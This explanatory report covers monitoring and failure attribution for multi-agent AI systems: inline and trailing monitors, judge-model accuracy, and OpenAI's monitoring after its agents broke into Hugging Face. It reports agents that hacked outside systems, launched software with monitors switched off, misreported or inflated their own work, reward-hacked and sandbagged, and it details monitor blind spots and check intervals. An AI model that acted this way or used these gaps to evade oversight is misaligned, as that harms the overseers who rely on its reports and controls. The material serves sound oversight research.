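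The models score severity from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the score at which Watcher steps in. Severity means the loss of control that an action would cause or reveal. A small, easily reversed tidy-up that nobody asked for scores 2. Reading a file of passwords unnecessarily scores 5, even if nothing has leaked. Overwriting the main branch of a shared code base scores 7. The most important factor is whether the user authorised the action, so the same deletion can score low in one run and high in another. A reviewer that sees the coder about to delete a customer table, but not the message requesting it, can't score the deletion properly.

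Watcher also has trailing monitors, which read a stretch of the session at intervals in the background. Because nobody is waiting for them, they can use more capable models. The default security monitor separately scores nine kinds of harm, including exposed passwords, data sent outside the organisation and insecure code. If a score passes a threshold, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. Another component, the Analyzer, shows flagged sessions to the customer's security team and can send alerts to the team's chat channel.

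The arrangement has two lines of reporting. The developer hears about a single action and decides on it at once, while the security team sees patterns across all developers and agents. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for customers, says that administrators can also lock rules and thresholds so that developers can't loosen them. In the terms used earlier, the organisation remains the principal and the developer has a limited veto.

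Apollo reports that the default configuration caught 92.9% of high-severity actions (8 to 10) and blocked none of the benign ones (1 to 3). It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. The test set contained 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, which Apollo created by inserting failures into real coding sessions. Apollo chose the models and thresholds based on their results in its own evaluations, so the figures may overstate the product's performance. The reported rates also exclude actions scored 4 to 7, including those near the default threshold of 6, which are the hardest to classify.

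The severity score measures danger, not the quality of the work. A coding agent that misreads a tax table but writes tidy code and saves it to its own branch would have every action approved. Apollo writes that trailing monitors can catch an agent that drifts off task or claims to have finished without checking, but the nine default scores all concern security. A company that wants to know which agent does good work would need to add a monitor with a rubric for quality.

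### Norm monitors

Multi-agent systems researchers studied automatic gatekeepers long before language models could act as agents. An electronic institution is a software environment, such as an online auction, in which independently written agents interact under explicit rules. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) gives each outside agent a "governor" that mediates everything it does in the institution. The governor lets through only messages the rules allow at that point, so a bid made after an auction closes never reaches the other participants.

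Other designs, called normative systems, specify what agents must, may and must not do. Agents can still disobey, but they face a penalty if they do. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (Modgil, Faci and colleagues, 2009) separates two jobs that a judge model usually combines. Observers report what happened, and monitors compare those reports with a formal representation of each norm to determine whether an agent has fulfilled or violated it. This separation makes it easier to tell whether a wrong verdict came from the observation or the comparison.

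Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, call a monitor imperfect for a norm if it can't always tell from its observations whether a run complied. Better sensors may be expensive or impossible, so the paper shows how to replace the norm with the best approximation that the monitor can check perfectly.

In the billing case, for example, a hypothetical rule might let the coder change a customer's record only after the tester has approved that customer. If the overseer's log records changes and approvals only by batch, the overseer can't tell whether a change made after an approval in the same batch was to the approved customer's record. The overseer can still check a weaker rule, that no record in a batch changes before the first approval in that batch. Any breach of this weaker rule also breaches the original, but the check will miss some breaches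 of the original.

Criado and Such (2017), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, present a method for reconstructing the actions a monitor did not see from those it did. In their evaluation, this significantly increased the number of norm violations and fulfilments the monitor detected.

All of this depends on rules precise enough for a program to check. For actions that Watcher's fixed rules don't settle, Apollo relies on a model's judgement of the context, because the same command can be necessary in one task and dangerous in another. The drawback is that a company has to test the judge model to find out which breaches it can't detect, whereas with a formal norm and a known log it could work this out in advance.

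### Judges and investigators that work afterwards

A judge that scores finished traces does not slow the agents down, and it can take the run's outcome into account. The response to a score depends on who receives it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how leading AI companies use separate models to read transcripts of their internal agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then decide whether the activity is concerning and what to do about it.

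*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles teams of agents for computational science. An orchestrator draws up a workflow that specifies the agents, their tools and who receives each agent's output. The agents write and run code for their parts, a judge model scores the execution, and this feedback guides a revised workflow. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Mimosa succeeded on 43.1% of tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from four sciences, and did better than a single agent or a fixed team. Other models benefited to different degrees.

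That success rate measures the whole loop, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is. The judge's preferences also shape the work, as they do when a judge is used for training. If it scores long explanations higher, the revised workflows will tend to produce them. Mimosa keeps full records of each execution, which would let a person check for this drift.

Outside investigators are usually the last to become involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Such investigators don't report to the managers of the run they examine, but they depend on the company for records and can investigate little if nobody kept a trace.

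### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI published several accounts of its internal monitoring between July and November 2026. They agree that the earlier monitoring had gaps but differ on what it covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks for reward. The monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. The technical report from later in August describes a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Under either description, some agents that could run programs and reach networks worked without anyone reading their reasoning.

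The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in was among the runs without this protection. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's customers could also use Codex's auto-review, an inline reviewer that its own research agents did not have. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

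According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool also reported suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. Detection alone was not enough, because an alert has to reach people who know what the run is supposed to do and have a rule for when to stop it.

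The August rules address both problems. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol models. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, uses tools. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

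In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how the early layers work. Small classifiers called activation probes first check the model's internal activity for warning patterns. A reviewing model then reads recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can write and run code to examine the evidence. Security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, and separate investigators look for signs of misalignment.

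OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through for further review, which also allows it to estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewers found 3 problems in the sample, there would probably be about 60 in all the activity the probes had passed. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model because the probes are so sensitive.

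For those two workloads, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even if OpenAI meets every target, a harmful action that starts just after a check could continue for 90 minutes, with 30 minutes until the next check, 30 more until an alert and another 30 while staff decide what to do. An inline reviewer would have to decide before the action ran, with much less information.

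Actual responses have been faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The September case is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened in July.

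By October, the monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal Codex use. The goal in the technical report is to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The August requirement excluded training and evaluation of models below Sol's level, and some uses of Sol-level models outside training and evaluation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed close monitoring and alignment tests as safeguards for internal deployment.

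Requiring monitoring for a workload does not guarantee that every run in it is monitored. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed several cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. An overseer that reads only the traces it receives can't notice the missing ones. To find those, someone has to compare the list of monitored runs with an independent record of everything that is running, such as the computing bill.

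## What must an overseer see to trace a joint result to one agent?

Suppose the billing migration finishes and the Swiss invoices are wrong. The overseer has a record of every agent's run, and the company wants to know which agent was at fault and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. Different mistakes could have produced the same wrong invoice, so how well the overseer can do this depends on what the record contains.

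### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Whether the task succeeded | Which agent caused a failure |
| Outputs | What each agent passed on, and in what order | What the agent had in front of it at the time |
| Inputs and instructions | What the agent had to do and what it could have known | Why it acted as it did |
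| Tool logs | Which commands ran, and what they returned | Whether they were the right commands |
| System state | What the files and database contained at each step | Which agent changed them, unless a tool log shows it |
| Written reasoning | What the agent wrote before it acted | Whether those considerations produced the action |
| The agent's own report | What the agent claims to have done | Whether the claim is true |

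In the Swiss case, the coder's output shows only that the code rounds wrongly. The coder may have been careless, or, as in the earlier example, the planner may have left the rounding rule out of the plan. It may also be that neither agent made the mistake, because the planner wrote the rule down but the software that passes messages between the agents cut the plan off at a length limit. An overseer needs to see the coder's input to tell these cases apart.

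An agent's own report is useful mainly as something to check. A tester may report that it compared 4,000 invoices when the tool log shows it compared 400. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder distortion. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game where each partner chose how much risk to take and the midpoint of the two choices decided the outcome. The partners then divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, agents claimed 0.03 more of the credit for a success than of the blame for a failure. People playing the same game showed a bias of 0.08.

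The agents' judgements of responsibility also had little connection with how far they had adjusted to their partners, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on self-reports for oversight. Their study tested one model in a game, so it is weak evidence about coding agents. Still, a company that has tool logs has little reason to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

### The decisive error

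A failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. The most important one for attribution is the decisive error, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* as the earliest step from which every feasible way of continuing the run ends in failure. The agent that acted at that step is responsible for the failure.

Under this definition, a mistake that someone can still correct is not decisive. Suppose the coder swaps two tax rates at step 12. The tester has instructions to compare tax lines, but at step 20 it reports a match without looking at them, and the new system goes live. Chen and colleagues would charge the failure to the tester, because the run could still have succeeded until the tester skipped the last remaining check.

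The failure is traced to the tester, even though the coder made the original mistake, because the company added a tester expecting the coder to make some mistakes, and this protection did not work. To be usable, the definition must also count only corrections that some agent had a duty to make. Language models vary from run to run, so there is nearly always some possible continuation in which an agent happens to reopen the right file and notice the problem. If such lucky corrections counted, failure would hardly ever be unavoidable before the last step. The overseer therefore has to read the agents' instructions to know their duties. If the company had told the tester to compare only invoice totals, the tester would have had no duty to check the tax lines, and the failure would be traced to the coder.

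An older definition, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), assigns responsibility to the agent that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Correcting the tax rates at step 12 would have produced the right invoices, so under this definition the coder is responsible. The two definitions can lead an overseer to blame different agents for the same run, so a company has to tell its overseer which one to use.

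Neither definition is enough for scoring individual agents. A coder that makes ten serious mistakes, all of which the tester catches, has no decisive errors. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts finding decisive errors with finding the mistakes that set off a chain of further ones and with listing every error in the trace. The full list is the most useful of the three for scoring the coder, although the decisive error is the most useful for explaining why the migration failed.

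### Three ways to search a trace

Automated failure attribution began with Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculations. A program assembled every system except Magentic-One, a team of agents that engineers designed by hand and whose logs are much longer. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and step in each log.

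The study then had the model GPT-4o look for the same agent and step in three ways:

1. All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
2. Step by step: the model reads from the beginning, decides at each step whether a mistake has occurred, and stops at the first one it finds.
3. Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

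On the Magentic-One logs, the results were as follows.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Tokens used, relative to all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57.0% | 4.4% | 1 |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 2.0 |
| Step by step | 36.0% | 7.9% | 5.1 |
| All at once for the agent, then step by step | 57.0% | 12.3% | 8.7 |

Random guessing would find the right agent in these logs 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time. A model that read the whole log at once was good at finding the agent, because it could see how each agent's work affected the others. It was worse at finding the step, probably because models have trouble locating one detail in a long text.

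A model that reads the log step by step judges each step without seeing the later ones. If the planner misspells a file name at step 6 and corrects it at step 7, the model may stop at step 6 and blame the planner. Binary search repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the error, and it can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 32 steps takes five decisions, and if each one is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the search reaches the right step only 33% of the time.

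Combining two procedures worked best because the first narrowed the search to one agent's steps. A near miss may be good enough if a person will read that part of the log anyway. Reading the log all at once came within five steps of the experts' answer in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 34% for reading it step by step. But in the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures almost never found the exact step.

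Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on Who&When. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 36%. On the shorter logs from the other systems, it named the right agent in 67% and the right step in 51%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step result on the Magentic-One logs, at 39%, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the best on the shorter ones, at 52%. The percentages appear to come from only 28 Magentic-One logs and 63 shorter ones, so the two Claude models' step results on the Magentic-One logs differ by only one log. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have seen it in training.

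Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of small open models. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of Qwen 2.5 7B as it read the logs. The classifier found the failing step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' internal activity contains information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it was trained on labelled logs from the same dataset and the model wasn't. The method also requires access to the judge model's internals, which a company has only if it runs an open model itself.

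An overseer that is often wrong about single runs can still be useful over many. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of the 2025 procedures correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company deciding which agent to improve first may need to know only that. But this works only if the errors are spread fairly evenly across agents, and later results give some reason to doubt that they are.

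### What the overseer gains from full traces

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the logs, a developer can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. They built a dataset with complete records, TraceElephant. It contains 220 failed traces from 380 runs of three systems: one that assembles a new team for each task, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components, and Magentic-One.

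A small program placed between the agents and the language model made the records by copying every request and response, so the agents needed no changes. Each trace also includes the agents' prompts, their tools and a description of the system's design.

The judge model, GPT-4o, could scan all the outputs and then open the full input and output of any step. It also had the correct answer to the task (or, for the coding agent, the test results). With full traces, it named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, these figures were 59.1% and 26.1%. The researchers then removed parts of the record.

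| What the judge model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Using the full trace instead of outputs alone raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for identifying the agent and 13 for identifying the step. The gain for the step was 76% in relative terms, because its accuracy started much lower. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing the description of the system. This fits the Swiss example, since outputs show the order of events but not what each agent knew.

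Most of these figures come from GPT-4o, now an old model. Current models do better on the Who&When outputs than GPT-4o did on full traces, although the two datasets use different definitions and runs. A stronger model can infer some of what is missing, but it can't infer that a length limit silently removed a line from the plan. A company will therefore probably still want to store inputs, but it will then have to protect a record full of customer names, prices and contract terms.

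In Magentic-One runs, the judge model found the decisive step only 8% of the time when it came in the first third of the run, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning mistakes often have no visible effect until much later, whereas late mistakes tend to leave a clear contradiction or a failed command. Decisive errors in Magentic-One were concentrated in the early steps, where the judge was least accurate. In the other two systems, its accuracy was about the same wherever the decisive step came in the run.

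A pattern like the one in Magentic-One could distort the scores of individual agents. If an overseer of the billing project misses early mistakes and blames later ones, it will score the planner too high and the coder and the tester too low. Averaging over a hundred runs would not remove this bias, because the errors all go in the same direction. The company could measure the bias by planting known mistakes in the plan and counting how often the overseer traces the failure back to them.

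### Re-running with one step changed

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it. The most direct test is counterfactual replay, which means restoring the system to its state just before the suspect step, changing that step and running the rest again.

Chen and colleagues added a replay test to their judge model. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and described what the agent should have produced at each one. The researchers replayed the run up to each suspect step, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and then checked whether the next three steps went as expected. This raised the judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and at identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%.

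The gain is small, and the test was weaker than the definition requires. The researchers stopped each replay after three steps because many runs still failed after a correction, and because longer replays drifted for unrelated reasons. They therefore tested whether the agents behaved better over those steps, not whether the task would have succeeded.

Any replay can succeed or fail by chance. Suppose the migration succeeds 30% of the time when the overseer restarts it from step 12 without changing anything. One success after a change is then weak evidence that the change made the difference. The overseer has to run both the changed and unchanged versions several times and compare how often each succeeds.

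Another approach repeats the whole task without changing anything and looks for actions that occur mainly in the failures. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted it from a standard method for finding software bugs. They ran each failed Who&When task 20 more times, used a language model to group equivalent actions, and ranked the actions in the original run by how suspicious they were. The top-ranked action belonged to the right agent in 57.6% of cases and was the right action in 29.4%. The method doesn't require judging whether an action was sensible, but it can confuse a cause of failure with something that accompanies it. For example, an agent that is already lost tends to repeat its searches, so repeated searches will look suspicious even if an earlier mistake caused them.

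Attribution took Ge and colleagues about 105 minutes on average, and up to 248 minutes for the most complex runs. Re-running also requires work that the company can repeat safely. It can migrate a copy of the billing database 20 times, but it can't send customers 20 sets of invoices.

An overseer can use less computation by having a model predict what a correction would have changed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, first trace the wrong result backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then labels where an error entered, which steps merely passed it on and which errors an agent later corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. Finally, the model judges whether a small repair to each of up to four remaining candidates would have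 made the run succeed.

This improved on the best earlier step-level results by 3.5 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs and 4.4 on the others. A prediction is weaker evidence than a replay, but the experts who labelled Who&When also judged what would have happened without re-running the systems. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with those experts, who could also be wrong.

Some methods give up this kind of reasoning to save time. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores steps without having a language model write anything, and reports 79% less computing time than the fastest method that uses one. The score depends partly on a step's position in the run. That helps if decisive errors cluster at certain positions, as they do in Magentic-One, but it could also count against a planner simply because planners act first.

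### When several attributions are reasonable

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two blame different steps. The same disagreement could arise in the billing project if the migration misses its deadline. One reviewer may blame the planner for leaving annual contracts until last. Another may think the order was sensible and blame the coder for taking three days over date formats.

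To measure how common this is, In and colleagues gave 289 logs to three experts, who worked independently. The experts marked every step they thought had led to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two experts marked 27.8%, and one expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

These figures show that experts disagree, but they probably overstate how often there are rival explanations. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a step that only one expert marked may be a minor fault that the others didn't think worth mentioning. The researchers also deliberately gave them no shared view of what a correct run should look like.

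TraceElephant's annotators shared a definition, including the rule about missed checks, and had to choose one agent and one step. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two studies use different measures, so their results can't be compared directly, but it seems likely that a clear rubric reduces disagreement without eliminating it. If an overseer names one step without indicating any doubt, the company can't see that careful reviewers might disagree.

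Instead, In and colleagues propose a ranked list. They ran each judge model three times and ranked the steps by how many runs had flagged them. They then scored each ranking against the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the shorter logs, against 0.31. A mixture of three models from different families, each run once, did better than any one model run three times, with a best score of 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs.

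The study concludes that earlier benchmarks understated how well models attribute failures. This is only partly convincing, because models get credit for ranking a reasonable step near the top, which is easier than naming the decisive one. The practical proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. Other researchers also consider more than a single agent and step. *ASCon* (2026) describes a failure as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of mistake, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that attribution can extend to whole chains of causes.

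For the Swiss invoices, an overseer that combined three reviews might report this:

| Agent and step | What happened | Reviews that flagged it | What the agent should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, step 3 | Left out the rounding rule | 3 of 3 | Listed the rounding rule for each country |
| Tester, step 20 | Compared only invoices in euros | 2 of 3 | Included every currency |
| Coder, step 12 | Followed the plan without asking | 1 of 3 | Asked why the old code treated Swiss invoices differently |

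The company can correct the planner's instructions immediately. The third line shows that the rubric still needs a rule on whether coders should question a plan. If the overseer had named only the planner, the company would not have learned that the tester skips currencies.

### Dividing the credit over many runs

Attribution explains one failure. To decide which agents to keep or upgrade, the company also needs to know how much each contributes over many runs, including the successful ones. It can find out by replacing agents with a default. Suppose the default agent is a cheap general-purpose model with a one-line instruction, and it can fill any of the three places. The company runs the migration many times on test data, with every combination of its own agents and defaults. The figures in this example are invented.

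| Places filled by the company's own agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Planner | 30% |
| Coder | 40% |
| Tester | 20% |
| Planner and coder | 60% |
| Planner and tester | 35% |
| Coder and tester | 55% |
| All three | 80% |

The simplest measure of an agent's contribution is how far the success rate falls when a default takes its place and the rest of the team stays the same. When developers use this number to train agents, they call it a difference reward:

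difference reward = success rate of the full team − success rate with this agent replaced

For the planner this is 80 − 55 = 25 points, for the coder 80 − 35 = 45, and for the tester 80 − 60 = 20. The three numbers add up to 90 points, but the company's agents together raised the success rate by only 60 points, from 20% to 80%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives the agents shares that add up to exactly 60 points. If the company's agents join a team of defaults one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the average rise in the success rate when it joins, taken over all possible orders. Three agents can join in six orders. The tester comes first in two of them and adds nothing. It adds 5 points when only the planner has joined before it, and 15 when only the coder has. In each of the two orders where it comes last, it adds 20. Its Shapley value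 is therefore (0 + 0 + 5 + 15 + 20 + 20) ÷ 6 = 10 points. The same calculation gives the planner 17.5 and the coder 32.5.

The two methods differ because these agents add more when they work together than the sum of what they add alone. Alone, the planner adds 10 points, the coder 20 and the tester 0, for a total of 30. The other 30 points come from pairs. The planner and the coder together add 10 more than the sum of their separate gains, the planner and the tester 5 more, and the coder and the tester 15 more. A tester that finds faults is of little use, for example, if the coder can't fix them. Removing either member of a pair removes all of the pair's extra gain. Difference rewards therefore count that gain twice, once for each member, so they sum to 30 + 2 × 30 = 90. The Shapley value gives each member half of the pair's extra gain.

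When agents duplicate each other's work, the difference reward instead gives them too little credit. If two testers catch the same faults, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero, even though removing both would do serious damage. The Shapley value would divide their joint contribution equally between them.

Which number the company should use depends on the decision. If it is considering replacing the tester with the default to save money, it should look at the 20 points it would lose, not the tester's Shapley value of 10. If it wants to divide a fixed sum among the vendors that supply the agents, the Shapley value is better because the shares add up to the total. Both numbers depend on the default, so a better default tester would lower the real tester's score even if the real tester's work stayed the same.

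Shapley values take more computation as teams grow. Difference rewards for three agents need four of the eight combinations, while Shapley values need all eight. For ten agents, the numbers are 11 and 1,024. Each combination also needs many runs, because a success rate from a handful of runs is unreliable. With 100 runs of each combination in the billing example, the tester's Shapley value of 10 would have a standard error of about 3 points, and its difference reward of 20 would have a standard error of about 6. Those 800 runs would take about 70 hours one after another, at roughly five minutes each, the average in the study by Ge and colleagues. A company with a larger team can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which agents can join, but the scores will be somewhat less precise.

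## How accurate are AI overseers, and what do their errors do to an agent's score?

The success rates in the last example assume that someone can tell which migrations worked. Often a judge model decides, and its mistakes then become part of each agent's score. A judge can miss a faulty run or flag a sound one, so the share of an agent's runs that it flags is:

flag rate = faulty share × recall + sound share × false-positive rate

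Suppose 20% of the coder's runs are faulty. A strict judge flags 95% of the faulty runs and 15% of the sound ones. That comes to 31% of all runs, so the coder scores 69%. A lenient judge flags 65% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones, so the coder scores 85%. Each judge is right on roughly nine runs in ten, yet their scores differ by 16 points.

### Judging whole runs

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on AI agents that operate Android phones. Its benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents in 68 apps. Two to four graduate students watched each run and marked it a success or a failure. Any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. About half the runs (53%) succeeded.

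The study combined six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the method mattered as much as the model. GPT-5-mini was right 76.4% of the time when it saw only the last screen, and 90.8% when it saw the agent's actions and 48 screenshots from across the run. The second method was the simplest of the six, and it came first or close to first with every model. Adding ever more screenshots didn't help if they had to be blurrier to keep the cost the same. GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very coarse ones.

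The models also erred in different directions. Wang and colleagues looked at the hardest runs, which at least four of the five more elaborate methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 hardest runs were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the final screen and missed evidence from earlier in the run. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 hardest runs were failures that the judges accepted. These judges overlooked conditions in the task, such as a request for the "nearest" car park, or accepted partly finished work.

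### Which judges rank agents correctly

A company choosing between agents may care more about how they rank than about their exact scores. Wang and colleagues used each of their 30 judges to rank 24 combinations of agent and task set, and compared each ranking with the one from human labels. They then checked which measures of a judge's quality predicted a correct ranking. A "positive" here is a successful run, so precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that had actually succeeded.

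| Measure of the judge's quality | Correlation with a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| F1 (high only if precision and recall are both high) | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) | 0.87 |
| Recall (share of real successes passed) | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.00 |

A judge with perfect precision can still rank two agents in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, agent A succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and ends each successful run on a confirmation screen. Agent B succeeds in 85 of 100 runs, but in 30 of those 85 it leaves the confirmation screen before stopping. No failed run ends on that screen, so a judge that passes only runs ending there never passes a failure, but it ranks A first because it passes 80 of A's runs and 55 of B's.

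The high correlations probably overstate the judges' accuracy slightly. Some of the six task sets are harder than others, so a judge gets part of the ranking right just by giving lower scores on the harder sets. Telling apart two agents on the same tasks is more difficult.

Judges also supply training rewards, and in one experiment their errors visibly harmed training. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent four times with the same settings, changing only the source of the reward.

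| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success afterwards, easy tasks | Success afterwards, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Judge using GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| Judge using GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Judge using Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The first row has an advantage because a rule-based checker also marked the final test. Among the three judges, the most accurate one still produced the best agent. The last two were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures, and its agent scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks. This might mean rewarding a bad run does more harm than failing to reward a good one. But the figures come from the best moment in each training run, and the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues call the result only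 suggestive.

### A judge whose notes never reached the gate

A judge sometimes records a fault without changing the agent's result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program played the customer in test conversations of five to nine messages. A judge model then passed or failed the agent on each of three points: whether it understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the whole conversation passed.

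In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but an analyst who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of the problems in the study involved several messages. In one test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should then check the cart for dairy. No single reply shows whether it did, and the judge classified the problem as a brand voice issue.

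There were two causes. First, the rubric had no category for keeping track of an order, required confirmations, recovering from a misunderstanding or safety, although half of the 30 recurring problems that people found were of these kinds. Second, the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The gate passed all 220 conversations in one set, although the judge wrote bug notes on 125 of them. Of these 125, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge marked 113 of those 114 as brand voice.

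Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge mostly noticed the defects and that the scoring system lost them. The program's design shows that the scoring system did lose the judge's notes. It is less clear that the notes were right, because the study doesn't report how many of the 125 described a real defect. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of its sample. If the two samples are similar, many of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would have blocked many sound orders. The company would need to add the missing categories, connect them to the gate and measure the gate's false-positive rate before relying on it.

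### Catching cheating and deliberate underperformance

When an overseer gives each trace a suspicion score, researchers can make it stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold for flagging a trace. To compare such overseers fairly, they fix the false-positive rate and measure recall. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is designed for this purpose and contains 10,919 traces of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them.

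METR focused on two behaviours, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting credit by evading the task's constraints, and the dataset includes 103 cases that arose without prompting. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs.

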